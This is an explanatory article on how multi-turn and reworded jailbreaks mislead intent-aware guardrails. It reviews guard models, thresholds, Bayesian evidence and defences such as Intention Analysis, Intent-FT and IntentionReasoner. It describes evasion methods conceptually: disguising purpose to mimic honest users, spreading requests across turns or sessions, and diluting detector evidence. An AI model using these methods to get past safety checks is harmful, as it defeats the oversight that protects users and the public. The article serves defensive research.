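# How multi-turn jailbreaks mislead intent-aware guardrails

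## What is an intent-aware guardrail, and what does manipulating intent mean?

A guardrail is any mechanism that checks a large language model's input or output and can block either. It may be a separate program or a tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the model. An intent-aware guardrail considers the user's words and also tries to infer their purpose. Purpose matters because the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. For example, a nurse and a poisoner may use identical words to ask how much of a medicine is fatal.

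A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get a model to produce content its rules forbid. Intent manipulation means presenting a harmful request so that a guardrail infers a harmless purpose. Attackers do this through the wording of one message or by spreading the request over several turns (one user message and the model's answer per turn). The guardrail runs normally throughout, but it infers the wrong purpose because the attacker wrote most of the text it receives.

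### One message through a guarded system

In a typical guarded system, a message passes through an input check, the main model and an output check before the system decides what the user sees. A guard model usually runs these checks. It is a separate classifier that labels messages or answers as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models.

The guard model first receives the user's message, often with some of the earlier conversation. If it labels the message unsafe, the system refuses and the main model need not run. Otherwise the message goes to the main model, which may answer or may refuse because of its own training. The draft answer then goes to the output check, and the system shows it, withholds it or replaces it with a refusal. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that an output check can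 still work after an unfamiliar jailbreak has got past the main model.

An output check can also come too late. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduced an open family of guard models, earlier open guard models needed the complete answer before they could classify it. By then, a chatbot that displays text as the model writes it would have shown the user the whole answer. One version of Qwen3Guard therefore scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

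OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a current system with more layers. A fast classifier checks only whether each conversation involves topics related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. Anything it flags goes to a second model, the safety reasoner, which assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity during generation. If it detects a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Astra's trained refusals are another layer. For biology, OpenAI trained them separately from the classifiers to make the layers less likely to fail on the same input. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds offline detection, which can find misuse after the conversation has ended.

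Either a separate guard model or the model that answers can therefore judge intent. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes both approaches. The company's main reasoning models learn its safety policies in training and reason about them before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Its separate safety reasoner takes a written policy and some content, and gives a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Developers can rewrite that policy without the retraining needed to change a model's learned refusals. But safety reasoning takes computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some launches.

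### From a conversation to a label

Most guard models follow a design from Meta. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) observed that tools for moderating online posts did not separate the risk in a user's message from the risk in an AI's reply. Users mostly ask for information and the AI mostly supplies it, so the two need different checks. Llama Guard uses one model for both checks and changes the instruction for each.

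The guardrail's input has four parts. The first is a taxonomy, which lists the harm categories the guardrail applies, with their definitions and exemptions. The other three are an instruction to assess either the user or the AI, the conversation, and the required output format. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories that the content violates.

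Behind the first word is a number. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and Liu and colleagues turn the scores of the two label words into a probability:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

Here u is the raw score for "unsafe" and s is the raw score for "safe"; the formula leaves out every other token. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for "unsafe" gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95. If a guard model is well calibrated, 95 in 100 messages given a probability of 0.95 are unsafe, but the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were often poorly calibrated.

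The guard model assigns a category only after it has classified the content as unsafe, so a request that looks harmless at the first step never gets a category. This design also has no separate output for the user's purpose. Anything the guard model infers about what the user wants has to be reflected in that one probability, along with everything else it infers from the text.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

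A guardrail turns the probability into a decision by using a threshold, the score at which it blocks a prompt. The classifier in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a small guardrail for prompts in Bangla, triggers a refusal when the unsafe score reaches 0.43. There is also a stricter threshold of 0.35 for uses where catching more unsafe prompts matters most. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the stricter threshold. If the score is too low for a refusal but the classifier's most probable label has a probability of 0.55 or less, the prompt is treated as doubtful and goes to review.

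Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's policy. Strict mode counts such content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Guard models are usually scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged. On the Aegis benchmark, the largest version of Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, a collection of real requests to a chatbot, loose mode did better, scoring 82.8 against 68.9 for strict. No single cut-off suits both collections, probably because the people who labelled them had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

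Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. The counts below are made up for an example in which testers ran 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless conversations through the same system at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the guard model missed (of 100) | 20 | 8 |
| Attacks that obtained a harmful answer (of 100) | 12 | 5 |
| Harmless conversations that the system blocked (of 1,000) | 10 | 60 |
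| Attack success rate | 12% | 5% |
| False refusal rate | 1% | 6% |

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain an answer the evaluator counts as harmful. At the threshold of 0.5, it is lower than the share of attacks the guard model missed, because the main model refused or harmlessly answered eight of the missed attacks. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that the system blocks. Each threshold produces a pair of error rates, missed attacks and false refusals, called an operating point. Here the higher threshold gives 20% missed attacks and 1% false refusals, and the lower gives 8% and 6%.

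The better choice depends partly on how rare attacks are. Among a million conversations that include 100 attacks, lowering the threshold would prevent seven harmful answers and block about 50,000 more harmless conversations. A developer worried about biological weapons might accept that trade-off, but the maker of a homework helper probably would not.

The same tension appears in real systems, even when they improve overall. In OpenAI's biology tests of model refusals, Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of the most severe requests, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

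Two published rates are comparable only if they count the same things. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a study of a guardrail for multi-turn conversations, defines the false refusal rate as the share of harmless conversations that the guardrail halts, which is a harder standard than counting messages. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful halt over twenty messages is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Comparing attack success rates takes the same care, because they depend on which layers were running. OpenAI's published jailbreak evaluations of Astra, for example, target the main model without the production classifiers.

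### Words, topics and purposes

The simplest guardrail looks for forbidden words. It takes little compute, but it blocks harmless sentences that contain a listed word and passes harmful sentences that contain none. Guard models can learn a similar fault from their training data. To counter this, the Qwen3Guard developers generated pairs of prompts with nearly the same sentence structure, one safe and one unsafe, so that the model would not learn to treat an ordinary verb as a sign of danger.

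A topic filter determines whether a message concerns a sensitive subject, regardless of its wording. Astra's first tier works this way. Such a filter has to be broad to be useful. OpenAI describes its small classifiers for areas such as biology and self-harm as "high-recall", meaning they miss little relevant content, and uses a slower safety reasoner for closer judgement. A virologist and a would-be attacker will both set off a virology filter, so topic alone is not enough to decide how to respond to either of them.

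To judge a message by its purpose, a guardrail has to work out what the user intends to do. For example, when a user expresses or implies an intention to harm themselves, Llama Guard's self-harm policy counts any reply that does not point to health resources as a violation, even a fully supportive one. The same reply to someone else might be acceptable. Qwen3Guard's policy likewise covers messages that try to elicit unsafe answers as well as messages on harmful topics.

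Purpose is the hardest of the three to check. Words and, usually, topics are plain from the text, but purpose has to be inferred from what the user chooses to reveal. Honest users often don't explain why they are asking, and dishonest ones can supply a false context. OpenAI's arrangements reflect this difficulty, since they also use evidence from outside the conversation. Vetted researchers can get more permissive settings, while accounts that the company considers high-risk get a model that refuses more.

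Knowing who is asking can greatly change what a system allows. On a set of tasks that involved writing proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that a software flaw is real), Astra completed 2.4% under its default settings and 92% with Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. OpenAI counts these as tasks that defenders need, but the default system refuses most of them because the request alone doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker.

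### Two meanings of "multi-turn"

Researchers use "multi-turn jailbreak" for two kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker whose request is refused learns something from the refusal and tries again. Every attempt contains the whole harmful request in some form. In the second, the attacker holds one conversation in which the purpose emerges gradually, and no single message need look harmful. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 attack methods, treats these as separate dimensions, called strategy refinement and dialogue escalation, that a method can combine.

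Repeated attempts exploit the guardrail's error rate. If each try had an independent 20% chance of success, five tries would succeed at least once 67% of the time, and an attacker who learns from refusals should do better. A gradual conversation exploits the guardrail's observation scope, which is how much it evaluates at once. The scope can be one turn, one session (a single continuous conversation), or several linked sessions. Li and colleagues list many refinement attacks as detectable from a single turn, but list the escalation attacks as detectable only from a full session or from linked sessions.

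*Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which popularised the phrase "intent manipulation", tested the first kind. It allowed up to five attempts per request, used the target model's previous response as feedback for the next attempt, and counted the request as a success if any attempt worked. As the algorithm is written, the target model received each attempt without the earlier ones, so a monitor that tracks conversations would have had no earlier turns to check.

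Most later monitors address the second kind. They are stateful monitors, guardrails that use information from earlier turns to judge the current one. *THRD* (2026), for instance, infers what it calls "cumulative intent" from the order and development of the whole conversation. Success rates from repeated attempts are therefore a poor measure of how well such a monitor works, and a monitor that does well on gradual conversations may still fail against someone who keeps retrying.

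OpenAI's system card for Astra contains tests of both kinds. In the "multiturn" test, automated attackers adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of a set number of attempts. Another test uses conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

Papers disagree about how well ordinary guard models already handle the second kind. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) lists Llama Guard among the systems that take conversation context into account, whereas *Conf-Guard* says that most classifiers target single turns and cannot use the history. Both are partly right. Llama Guard's input format has allowed long conversations since 2023, but Inan and colleagues built its original training set from only the first message of each dialogue. To make a multi-turn version of Llama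 Guard 3, a later release, *TRACE* (2026) had to supply the full conversation and add explicit instructions to consider where it was heading.

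## Does working out the user's intent first protect a model from misleading wording?

Some newer defences make a model write out the user's purpose before it answers or classifies the message, which ordinary guard models don't do. These defences work well when the harmful request is still readable in the message, for example in the middle of a long story, but much less well when the attacker has reworded the request into something an honest user could have written.

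The simplest of these defences, Intention Analysis, is a pair of prompts. Deliberative alignment and Intent-FT train the main model to reason before it answers. IntentionReasoner is a separate guard model that can also rewrite a doubtful request.

### Asking for the purpose in a prompt

Many jailbreaks surround a harmful question with a long, harmless-looking scenario. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, argued that the scenario takes up so much of a model's attention that the model overlooks the question. In the first step of their defence, the model receives the user's message with an instruction to identify its essential intention, focusing on safety, ethics and legality, without answering it yet. In the second, the model receives this whole exchange with an instruction to answer the original message while following its safety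 rules. The method needs no training, so a developer can add it to any chat model.

The researchers tried it on eight models from 2023 and 2024. On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak defences of its own, the average attack success rate over five kinds of attack fell from 79.0% to 2.85%. GPT-3.5 already resisted most attacks, and its average fell from 3.96% to 0.16%. Writing out the intention increased Vicuna-7B's time per request from 10.2 seconds to 17.3. A version that combines both steps in one prompt avoids most of the delay, but it protected a weaker model, ChatGLM-6B, poorly. On that model, 39.0% of one set of attacks succeeded with the single prompt, compared with 6.12% with two separate prompts.

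Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method does not significantly harm helpfulness, but their results varied by model. They used AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. Llama3-8B's win rate fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, while Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

One of their experiments suggests that the gains don't depend entirely on identifying the user's intent correctly. They replaced the correct intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens. Protection weakened, but even when every stated intention was wrong, the attack success rate stayed below 10%, far lower than without the defence. The researchers suggest that the format of the exchange provides some of the protection. Reminding the model about safety probably helps too, but it can't account for the whole effect, because a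 defence that only reminds the model to be responsible left Vicuna-7B with an average attack success rate of 48.0%.

A model can also identify the user's purpose correctly and still give a harmful answer instead of refusing. Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B both identified nearly all the hidden intentions in one set of attacks, but Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of them and MPT-30B to 19.3%.

Later tests found weaker protection and more refusals of harmless requests. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, compared defences on two small models. In one comparison, Intention Analysis lowered the attack success rate from 2.51% to 0.50% but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 8.0% to 32.4%. Intention Analysis also gives its instructions in a prompt, which shares the model's context with the attacker's text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026),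 in *Reactivating Alignment*, note that some attacks override safety instructions given this way.

### Training a model to reason about written rules

Developers can train the reasoning into the model instead of relying on a prompt. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this for its o-series reasoning models. Earlier training methods used safety rules to label examples but never showed the rules to the model, which had to work them out from the labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules directly.

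Training begins with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. OpenAI places the relevant rules before each safety-related prompt, and the model generates reasoning and answers that refer to the rules, so people don't have to write any answers. A second model, which is also given the rules, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a final reinforcement learning stage, the second model scores new answers and the first model learns to reason in ways that score higher.

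The method's rules also specify how the model should respond once it has inferred the user's purpose. In OpenAI's published example, a user encodes a request for help evading the police and tells the model not to reveal the decoded text. The model, o1, decodes the request in its private reasoning, recognises the trick, checks the policy and refuses. The purpose was explicit once o1 had decoded the message. OpenAI reports that o1 achieved a better trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time.

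Training a model to reason about safety doesn't fully replace its earlier behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on safety reasoning produced by other models. The trained models still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning about safety. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had led to an unsafe answer got safe answers more than half the time.

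The unsafe answers also resembled the original model's behaviour more closely than the safe ones. Generating eight answers and choosing the one least like the original model's cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The result may not apply to OpenAI's much larger models, which learned from their own reasoning. But it shows that a model can learn to reason about safety and still act on that reasoning inconsistently.

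### Fine-tuning on stated intentions

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) combined the two approaches in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. Their method, Intent-FT, keeps the explicit statement of purpose from Intention Analysis but teaches it through fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). They wanted a defence that depended less on each model's existing ability to spot hidden harm.

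The training set contains 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. For each disguised request, a larger model received the plain request behind it and generated reasoning that connects the two, followed by a safe reply. The harmless examples pair a short statement of purpose with a normal answer. None of the statements labels a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead to a wrong refusal. After training, a marker at the end of each user message prompts the model to begin its response by stating the user's purpose.

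The researchers tested three models on 100 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. PAIR and Adaptive Attack revise their input over many attempts. DeepInception uses a fixed fictional frame, and prefilling supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Harmful fine-tuning retrains the model on harmful examples. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for harm, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. Each cell below gives the attack success rate with no defence, with Intention Analysis and with Intent-FT, in that order.

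| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 88% / 32% / 19% | 99% / 89% / 22% | 98% / 60% / 40% |
| DeepInception | 49% / 0% / 0% | 63% / 0% / 6% | 86% / 0% / 0% |
| Adaptive Attack | 90% / 17% / 7% | 99% / 92% / 49% | 63% / 48% / 0% |
| Prefilling | 41% / 10% / 3% | 56% / 36% / 3% | not tested |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 71% / 62% / 0% | 70% / 54% / 0% | not tested |

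Intent-FT did better than Intention Analysis in almost every case, and no attack succeeded against it more than 49% of the time. Both defences stopped nearly all attempts that used the fixed fictional frame. PAIR, which rewords the whole request, still succeeded against Intent-FT 19% to 40% of the time. The comparison on GPT-4.1-mini somewhat favours Intent-FT, because the researchers used the cheaper one-prompt version of Intention Analysis there.

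XSTest measures false refusals using harmless questions that contain alarming words. On 250 of its prompts, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often with Intent-FT than with no defence, while Intention Analysis made them more cautious. One question was how to "smash" an exam. The Intent-FT model took this to mean doing well, but models with other defences refused or took the question to be about cheating. Losses in ordinary ability were mostly small. Llama lost 4.8 percentage points on a science test and Qwen lost none.

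Yeo and colleagues also gave untrained models the intentions that the trained models had written, as extra context for PAIR attacks that had previously succeeded. The attacks then worked much less often on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini, but Qwen improved little, probably because it was less inclined to refuse. An accurate statement of the user's intent therefore helps, though Zhang and colleagues found that an inaccurate one can also leave a model safer than no statement.

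### Rewriting a doubtful request

A guardrail that can only allow or block a request has to make a hard choice when the request's purpose is unclear. The guard model in *IntentionReasoner* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead reasons about possible harmless and harmful purposes, then classifies the request as completely unharmful, borderline unharmful, borderline harmful or completely harmful. The system refuses only completely harmful requests. For a borderline harmful request, the guard model writes a safer version that keeps the legitimate part, and the main model answers that version.

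The researchers built a training set of about 163,000 requests, each with reasoning, a label and a rewritten version where appropriate. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct labels, safe and useful rewrites, and short outputs. On six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version had an attack success rate of 1.2% and a false refusal rate of 0.0%. The rates for WildGuard, an earlier guard model, were 5.6% and 20.4%.

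The gap in false refusals comes partly from the way Shen and colleagues counted them. They counted a false refusal whenever WildGuard labelled a harmless request harmful, but for IntentionReasoner they counted only direct refusals. IntentionReasoner could therefore label a harmless request "borderline harmful" and rewrite it unnecessarily without affecting its score. If the rewrite changed the question, the user might get an answer to something they hadn't asked.

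WildGuard also helped to judge the rewrites, both in training, where they earned a reward if it rated them safe, and in the benchmark tests. A rewrite that exploited a blind spot in WildGuard could have passed both times. Four of the six benchmarks also come from the same sources as the training data, so these scores probably overstate how well the system would handle unfamiliar requests.

A separate jailbreak test used a different judge, Llama Guard 3. Five attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 40% of the time on average with no guard model, 6.8% with Llama Guard 3 as the guard, and 0.8% with IntentionReasoner. This is encouraging, but the test had only 50 requests per attack, and the attackers did not adapt their wording to get past IntentionReasoner.

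### Why wording is weak evidence

All of these defences infer the purpose from the message. How much a message reveals about its author depends on how often honest and malicious users would each write it, and on how many malicious users there are. Bayes' rule combines these quantities:

P(malicious | wording) = L × p / (L × p + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of users who are malicious. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely a malicious user is to use the wording than an honest user is.

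Suppose that one user in 1,000 is malicious and that malicious users are 50 times as likely as honest ones to use a certain wording. Someone who uses it then has about a 4.8% chance of being malicious. Among a million users, for example, the wording might come from 500 of the 1,000 malicious users (50%) and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones (1%). A guardrail that blocked everyone who used it would block about 20 honest users for each malicious one.

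Attackers can make this worse by imitating how honest users write. If a malicious user is only 1.2 times as likely as an honest user to write a given message, the probability of malice is 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.999), or about 0.12%, barely above the guardrail's starting estimate of 0.10%. For malice to be more likely than not, a malicious user would have to be more than 999 times as likely to write that message.

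Stating the user's purpose first doesn't change these figures for a given message, because the model infers the purpose from the same text and this adds no evidence. Stating the purpose can help the model detect a request obscured by a long scenario, and that request may be strong evidence of intent. But if honest and malicious users would write the same message, reasoning about it can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the user's identity or later turns.

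Benchmarks can hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of their requests than of ordinary traffic. If half the requests in a test are malicious, a request with wording that attackers are 50 times more likely to use has a 98% probability of being malicious, not 4.8%. A classifier can do very well on such a test and still be wrong about most of the people it flags in real use.

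A developer may still decide that a model should refuse when malice is unlikely, if the possible harm is severe enough. That decision depends on how dangerous the answer is, and the developer could make it without inferring anyone's intent.

### Testing the defences with honest-looking requests

Zhuang and colleagues tested these defences with harmful requests reworded so that their purpose seemed harmless. They ran this attack and several older ones on GPT-4o, with and without Intention Analysis. The results below are for AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests.

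| Attack on GPT-4o | No Intention Analysis | With Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 96.73% | 1.34% |
| DeepInception | 93.65% | 7.50% |
| FlipAttack | 90.38% | 76.35% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, original version | 97.12% | 53.08% |
| Zhuang and colleagues, strongest version | 98.08% | 97.12% |

Intention Analysis almost completely stopped ReNeLLM, an older attack that places the request inside a scenario, but had almost no effect on the strongest version of the new attack. On the other three collections of requests, that version succeeded 87% to 94% of the time despite the defence. FlipAttack, which distorts the text rather than disguising the purpose, also kept most of its success.

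The study used o1 to test deliberative alignment. The original attack misled o1 less often than an undefended GPT-4o, succeeding on 78.65% of AdvBench requests compared with 97.12%. After the researchers adapted the attack to reasoning models, its success rate on o1 rose to 96.54%. Across all four collections of requests, it ranged from 88.25% to 96.54%. The researchers blame these high rates partly on exemptions in the written rules, which allow some kinds of content even when the purpose is harmful.

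These results fit the argument from Bayes' rule. ReNeLLM leaves a harmful request for the model to find, whereas the new attack removes much of the evidence that would tell an attacker from an honest writer. Zhuang and colleagues did not test Intent-FT or IntentionReasoner. The closest evidence for Intent-FT is its result against PAIR, which also rewords the whole request and succeeded against Intent-FT up to 40% of the time.

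### How far to trust the result

The high success rates, about nine in ten, may overstate how often the models gave dangerous help. Gemini 1.5 Flash helped reword the requests and also judged whether the attack had worked. When judging, it saw the reworded request, not the original. It could therefore count an answer as a success for merely adding detail to the reworded text, even if the rewording had removed most of the danger.

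The harm scores suggest that this often happened. Gemini also rated the harmfulness of each reworded request from 0 to 5. For the strongest version of the attack on o1, the mean scores on the four collections were only 0.95 to 1.61. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the purpose reduced the harm. They give no harm scores for the comparison with Intention Analysis on GPT-4o, so it is unclear how harmful the requests counted in the 97.12% were.

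Another version of the attack, which obscured the request less, succeeded on o1 83% to 95% of the time, with higher mean harm scores of 2.20 to 3.15. The same model produced both sets of scores, so these need the same caution. Even so, they suggest that the attack found a real weakness and not just a flaw in the scoring.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) assessed eight attacks on three open models with three judges. One attack, which relies on languages that are rare in training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% according to a language model that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request. Zhang and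 colleagues used refusal phrases to judge most of their tests of Intention Analysis, so some of the attacks they counted as successful may also have produced harmless answers.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same unaltered harmful requests 100 times each, and the stricter judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Zhuang and colleagues allowed up to five attempts, which makes their rates higher than they would be with a single try. The effect was probably modest for the strongest version of the attack on o1, because its successes took only 1.3 to 1.5 attempts on average.

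A larger problem is that the tested models are old. Zhuang and colleagues presented the work in November 2025, but GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current layered systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The underlying difficulty remains, because a newer model still can't distinguish between two users who send the same words.

Zhuang and colleagues warn that making the rules stricter for requests that resemble the attack could obstruct legitimate academic writing and text editing. A student summarising research on break-ins and an attacker posing as that student may send nearly identical messages, and there are likely to be far more students than attackers. The researchers leave how to tell them apart as an open problem.

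## Why can a request spread over several turns pass unnoticed?

One message may contain too little evidence of the user's purpose, while later turns may add more. A harmful request spread over several turns can pass unnoticed if the guardrail doesn't assess the turns together, or if it does but fails to recognise what they mean in combination.

### What a guardrail can know at each scope

The same message can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before it. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety, includes a case about a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. An earlier message gives the vehicle's height as 2.26 metres in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. The final request is the same in both, so a guardrail that reads only that request can't determine whether the vehicle will fit.

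The researchers tested four current models on 60 such pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the user's plan in 3.3% of trials when the danger was present and in 73.3% when the earlier message had removed it. GPT-6 Sol's figures were 17.2% and 85.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3 showed similar differences. Current models therefore use earlier turns, at least when one of them plainly states the decisive fact, which an attacker has every reason to leave out.

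Li and colleagues distinguish guardrails by how much of an interaction they can inspect. A guardrail with a scope of one turn receives only the current message and perhaps the model's answer to it. It can catch an openly harmful request, even late in a long conversation. But it can't detect a purpose that depends on earlier messages, because a short follow-up question may mean very little on its own.

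A guardrail with a scope of one session has access to every message and answer in the conversation. It can detect that the subject is drifting towards something dangerous, that the user keeps returning to a refused request, or that several harmless-looking answers add up to a harmful one. It still doesn't have access to the user's other conversations.

Some attacks divide a task among separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere. Others explore several versions of a conversation in parallel. Each conversation may look ordinary, so a guardrail has to identify which ones belong together and then compare them to detect the pattern.

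Li and colleagues reviewed 45 attack methods and judged how much of the conversation is needed to expose the harmful purpose of each. A single turn is enough for 6 by their judgement, while 28 require the full session and 11 require linked sessions or linked versions of a conversation. These are judgements about how each attack works. They did not run guardrails against the 45 methods, and their experiments covered only attacks within one conversation. The proportions also describe published research, which may not resemble what attackers do in practice.

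As Li and colleagues point out, a monitor with a wider scope can update its estimate after every turn and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without waiting for the conversation to end.

### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule shows what a guardrail loses by judging turns separately. If the turns are independent pieces of evidence, their likelihood ratios multiply:

P(malicious | turns 1 to n) = p × L₁ × … × Lₙ / (p × L₁ × … × Lₙ + 1 − p)

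Here p is the share of conversations that are attacks, and each L is the likelihood ratio for one turn.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a user sends four messages, each three times as likely to appear in an attack as in an ordinary conversation. The probability of an attack is 0.3% given any one message, 0.9% given two, 2.6% given three and 7.5% given all four. A guardrail that sends conversations for closer checking at 5% would do so at the fourth message if it combined the evidence, but would pass all four if it judged each message alone.

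Even then, the probability of an attack would be 7.5%, which may justify a closer look but seldom a refusal. An attack would become more likely than not only after seven such messages.

The same calculation shows why splitting a request across sessions works. If the user sends the four messages in four separate conversations, a guardrail that considers only one session at a time never gets above 0.3%.

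The assumption of independence fails in real conversations because people tend to stay on a subject. Someone who has asked one question about chemistry is likely to ask another, whatever their purpose, so the second question adds less evidence than it would on its own. If each of the last three messages were only 1.5 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless conversation, given what came before, the four together would give a probability of attack of about 1.0%, not 7.5%. A guardrail that ignored this would greatly overestimate the risk in long, harmless conversations about sensitive subjects.

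Dependence between messages can also strengthen the evidence. Two questions may each be common among honest users but rarely occur together except in attacks. Neither question is suspicious alone, so multiplying their separate likelihood ratios would miss the pattern. A guardrail has to judge the combination, which is harder than adding up a score for each message.

### Why supplying the history is not enough

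Most guard models can accept a whole conversation, but a classifier trained on single messages may not recognise the signs of a harmful request in a long exchange. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* that researchers developed and validated most jailbreak defences for single prompts.

One such defence is circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against it 3.8% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54.2% of automated attempts with Crescendo, a gradual multi-turn attack, succeeded. Part of the gap may come from differences other than the extra turns, because the attacks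 and judges differed and each Crescendo attempt could back up and retry up to ten times. But the results do show that a defence's very good single-turn score can be a poor guide to how well it works in conversations.

Guard models may also rely heavily on the end of a conversation. *PsychoPass* (2026) measured this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.575 on six-turn conversations and 0.494 without the last two turns. Two simple classifiers that track the overall shape of a conversation scored 0.65 and 0.62 on the first four turns. The early turns therefore held some evidence that the guard model didn't use, though none of these classifiers was accurate enough to rely on.

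#### Harmless text can dilute the evidence

Giving a detector more of the conversation can make detection worse. Suppose it gives one message a score of 0.9 and nine others 0.1. If it averages the scores, the conversation gets only 0.18. Using the highest score instead would avoid this, but wouldn't help when no single message looks harmful.

Sheta and colleagues looked for this effect in the detector GradSafe. It adds an agreeable reply to the user's text and calculates how the parameters of the model it protects would have to change to make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to produce a similar pattern of changes, and GradSafe scores a new text by how closely its changes match that pattern. The researchers compared attack conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The table gives the AUROC for two models.

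| What the detector scored | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks written by people | Llama 3.1 8B, successful Crescendo attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, attacks written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user message, keeping the highest score | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Three user messages at a time, keeping the highest score | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All user messages together | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

On Llama, detection got worse as the detector's input got longer, which is what dilution would cause. On Qwen, including the full history helped slightly, but every score was close to chance. Dilution is therefore a risk for some detectors but not all.

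The Crescendo results are more worrying because GradSafe scored well below 0.5, which means it usually rated the attackers' messages as safer than ordinary conversation. GradSafe was given only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content usually appeared in the model's answers.

#### Earlier answers can make the next request look ordinary

Once a model has supplied some background, a user can ask about it without repeating the words that would trigger a filter. The model's answers then become part of the context it uses to interpret the next request.

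Bullwinkel and colleagues studied this in two versions of Llama 3 8B by training a classifier to recognise the internal activity that accompanies harmful single-turn answers. It was more than 99% accurate on new single-turn examples. They then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many earlier turns they gave the model. The more turns they included, the less of the answer the classifier labelled harmful. In most cases, the largest drop came when they added the first earlier turn. Because the text of the answer never changed, the history must have caused the shift, but five conversations are too few to establish how common the effect is.

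The result was nearly the same when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message. The content of the history seems to have mattered more than whether the earlier answers were presented as the model's own. Other attacks may be more sensitive to form. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reported that identical content could produce different outcomes depending on how it was structured.

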